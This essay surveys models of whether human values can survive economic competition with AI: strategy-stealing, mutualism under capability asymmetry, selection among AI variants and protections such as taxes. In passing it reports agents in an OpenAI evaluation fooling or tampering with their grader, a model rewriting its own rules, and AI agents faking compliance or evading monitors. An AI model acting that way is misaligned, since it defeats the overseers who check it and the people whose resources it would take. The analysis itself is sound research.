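AI competitors' lower costs are established for some tasks and assumed for the rest. Even a small cost advantage can cancel the whole benefit of a minority's greater patience. If the minority's discount factor is 0.97 and its rivals' is 0.95, a 1% higher gross return for the rivals lowers the minority's break-even cost from 2.1% to 1.1%. But a minority can usually hire the same AI agents and get the same costs, unless it values human work for its own sake. If AI labour would raise such a group's gross return by a quarter, the group gives up 20%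 of the gross return it could earn and loses half of its relative wealth in about three periods.

### Can other values copy the winning strategy?

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents who spend resources on things they enjoy may lose out to agents who put everything into survival and reproduction. Art, leisure and perhaps even consciousness could disappear this way, even if nobody wanted that. His remedy was global coordination through a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could stop the most ruthless agents from multiplying or change the rules so that other agents fare equally well.

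Bostrom's agents spend resources on what they value in every period. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered agents who postpone this spending. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with alien goals uses to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources can use an analogous one to gain about as much. Influence here means flexible influence, which its holders can later use for whatever they want.

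Suppose such an AI controls 1% of all resources and people control 99%. People could form 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group copies the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each can expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people can expect to keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. It is less reassuring for a minority, because a group that starts with 1% can expect to keep only 1%.

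Christiano and his readers listed many ways the assumption could fail. Developers may find it easier to train AI systems for goals that are easy to check, such as profit, than for goals such as human welfare. Agents can coordinate more easily around simple goals. Some groups are easier to manipulate than others. In the argument, agents compete for a fixed prize, but an agent that doesn't mind destruction can extract concessions by threatening to destroy what others value.

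Some values also require living people, whom their holders must feed and protect. The resulting disadvantage is limited if the expense doesn't grow with the group's wealth. Suppose a group has $100 million, earns 5% a year, spends $1 million a year on protecting its members and reinvests the rest. Its rivals earn the same return and reinvest everything. The expense takes 1% of the group's wealth in the first year and a smaller percentage each year after that. In the long run, the group's wealth relative to its rivals' falls by a fifth, as if it had paid $20 million at the start. If the expense grew as fast as the group's wealth, its relative wealth would shrink toward zero.

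Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't. An AI that defers to its users will go along with those mistakes, while an AI pursuing its own goals can exploit them. People may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy. They could ask their AI to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and the AI would be as good as its rivals at judging which resources are useful. This answers the objection only if people can build an AI that is that capable and that obedient. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to AI systems with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

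Carl Shulman estimated how far a civilisation might fall behind in a race to settle other galaxies if it postponed its other goals until the race was over. One civilisation wants to create happy lives, while its rival only wants to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes at each stop, but the first civilisation's probes also carry instructions to create happy lives once there is nowhere left to expand. These instructions take up hardly any storage, so he suggested that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. When the rival's probes have travelled 10 billion light years, the first civilisation's probes are a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light.

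The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually eliminate those who bear it. Robin Hanson, who had written about such races, agreed that this could work for colonisers who control a large part of the frontier and are patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first.

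Shulman's argument and Bostrom's are compatible, since the cost is tiny for agents who can wait and large for agents who want to enjoy life in the meantime. But agents who wait must still have both their wealth and their values when the competition ends. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in animals. But this only protects instructions that nobody edits. In Chassang's simulations, the model kept rewriting its own rules, and sharing with humans declined. Waiting agents must also be able to defend their wealth. If attack is easier than defence, they have to keep spending on weapons and may never get to spend on what they value.

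### When the AI no longer needs people

Humanity could become the minority. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people could then rely on mutualism, a relationship that leaves each side better off than it would be alone. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI has its own goals and gives people resources only because it needs their cooperation.

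Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need 25% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI could produce only 60% as much without people's cooperation, it would give up at most 40% of the resources to keep that cooperation. Both sides therefore benefit if people get between 25% and 40%. If the AI could produce 75% as much alone, no division would benefit both sides. If it could produce everything alone, it would lose by giving people anything.

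This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If its output doubles both with and without human help, the fraction of output that depends on people stays the same. Competition between AI systems for human partners raises the human share only up to the same limit.

People can also do badly while the AI still depends on them entirely. Suppose human labour and institutions need only 10% of resources to keep going, and people would lose half of their former welfare if negotiations failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them with that 10%. By Mohseni's formula, this gives them about 52% of their former welfare, slightly more than the 50% they would have if they refused.

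The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that what people add to output must be worth more than the resources they need.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when negotiations fail. In the example above, they would have to be able to destroy more than 25% of a fully independent AI's output. Such a threat would protect people if the AI gave in to it, but the relationship wouldn't be mutualism, because the AI would be better off without them.

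Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. This might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. Losing bargaining power also needn't make people poorer if the AI can't or doesn't take what they already have. But they are in danger if it can outbid them for land and energy, and an AI whose goals can absorb any quantity of resources would have a reason to do so.

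An AI that cares about people could still leave them enough, but selection may remove it. In Mohseni's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves people 25% gives up far more than the 1% that the most patient minority could give up and still survive against rivals with a discount factor of 0.99. It survives only if something penalises its competitors. If monitors catch selfish variants 40% of the time and confiscate half of their resources, the expected penalty is 20%, which is less than the 25% the caring variant gives up, so selfish variants spread. If monitors confiscate 80%, the expected penalty is 32%, and selfish variants die out. But if the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, selfish variants die out only if they start at less than about 22% of it.

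### Which protections keep a minority's share

A minority that can't offset the cost of its preference by being patient can look for protection. The main forms of protection require different conditions, and some preserve the minority's income but not its share.

| Protection | What it can preserve | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the same assets as rivals | Share of wealth | Secure property and spending as low as the rivals' |
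| Owning a scarce asset | Income from selling access | No substitute and no competing seller |
| Trading only within the group | Income inside the group | Patience and enough useful products |
| Helping only AI systems that help people | Generous AI systems | Accurate judgement and AI dependence on that help |
| Taxes that fund transfers | A fixed minimum share | Power to collect from every large rival |
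| A law that imposes the same cost on everyone | Share of wealth | Enforcement against every rival |

Property rights alone may only slow the decline in people's share of wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a possible future in which advanced AI respects human property and both people and AI accumulate capital, but the AI takes a growing share of the economy. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital, and theirs grows by 2% a year while the AI's grows by 20%. After 20 years, people are 49% richer but own about 26% of the total. If those rates continue, their share tends to zero even though they keep getting richer. Owning part of the faster-growing AI economy would remove the gap in returns, but to keep their share, people would still have to spend as little as the AI does.

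If AI agents need a scarce site or component, its owner can charge for it and use the income to cover the cost of a non-profit preference. Mohseni shows that this fails if several identical groups sell the same thing, because they undercut each other until none is better off than with no deal. The income also goes only to the owner, so a small group that controls computing could stay rich until AI is nearly independent, while everyone else loses their bargaining power much earlier.

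Selective trade is meant to keep money among people who will spend it with each other. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models two agents who can buy from each other or supply themselves. An agent who supplies itself keeps its money. If each spends everything on the other, each holds half of all the money on average, so a dollar must buy at least twice as much satisfaction from the other agent to make up for having half as many. In some equilibria with more agents, the weaker ones buy nothing from much more capable AI systems.

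*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people, one AI and a single unit of money. The first person gets a benefit of 100 from buying from the AI but only 5 from buying from the second person. The AI spends money only on itself, so a person who buys from it never gets the money back. The second person gets a benefit of 100 from buying from the first and 80 from buying from the AI, so the money always returns to the first. If the first person keeps buying from the second, they get a benefit of 5 every other period, which is worth more than a single 100 if their discount factor is above about 0.975. A less patient person would buy from the AI, which ends the exchange.

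Both results rely on the AI keeping its money away from people, and Cai and colleagues also assume that the total amount of money never changes. In a growing economy, people who traded only with each other could preserve their own income while the AI's wealth grew. Their refusal to trade with the AI also wouldn't slow it if it didn't need their products.

Lo and Zhao study a more active kind of selectivity, in which people help only the AI systems that have helped them. Copies of a model share software and equipment, so one failure can stop them all, and people can decide which to restart. Suppose each selfish copy leaves two copies in a normal year, while each helpful copy leaves only 1.2, or 40% fewer. In one year out of ten, a failure stops every copy, and people restart only the helpful ones. A family of purely selfish copies dies out in the first such year. The family that grows fastest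 in the long run is one in which a quarter of the copies are helpful.

Help from people thus acts as insurance, which lets a preference survive at a cost far above the break-even level for patience. The insurance loses its value if selfish copies can manage without it. In this example, selection favours no helpfulness at all once about 22% of selfish copies survive a failure, whether they restart themselves or people restart them by mistake. Lo and Zhao add that judging AI systems takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have a reason to leave it to others. Human help is also limited, so each AI system gets less of it as the AI population grows.

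A tax that funds payments to a minority can keep it from vanishing even when its preference costs enough to eliminate it otherwise. Suppose the preference costs 2% of the gross return each period, and the minority otherwise saves as much as its rivals. If a tax takes 1% of everybody's wealth each period and pays a tenth of the revenue to the minority, the minority's share settles at about 3.4% instead of tending to zero. A law that makes every competitor bear the same 2% cost would preserve the minority's share without any transfer. Competitors in a country without the law could still outgrow those who obey it, which is why Bostrom wanted coordination to be global.

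Enforcement is harder when AI agents can deceive the enforcer. Lo and Zhao find that penalties must be high enough to discourage selfishness but low enough that agents don't do better by faking compliance or evading control. They note that in the OpenAI evaluation that produced the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Even when people succeed in imposing good conduct, it can erode after the restrictions end.

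Hanson hopes people could live off what they own under laws that both they and AI systems accept. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain from continued trade. Mohseni objects that those gains shrink to nothing as AI becomes independent. The law would then need an enforcer still strong enough to penalize the AI heavily, or an AI that enforces it willingly. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition to more independent systems, because any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.
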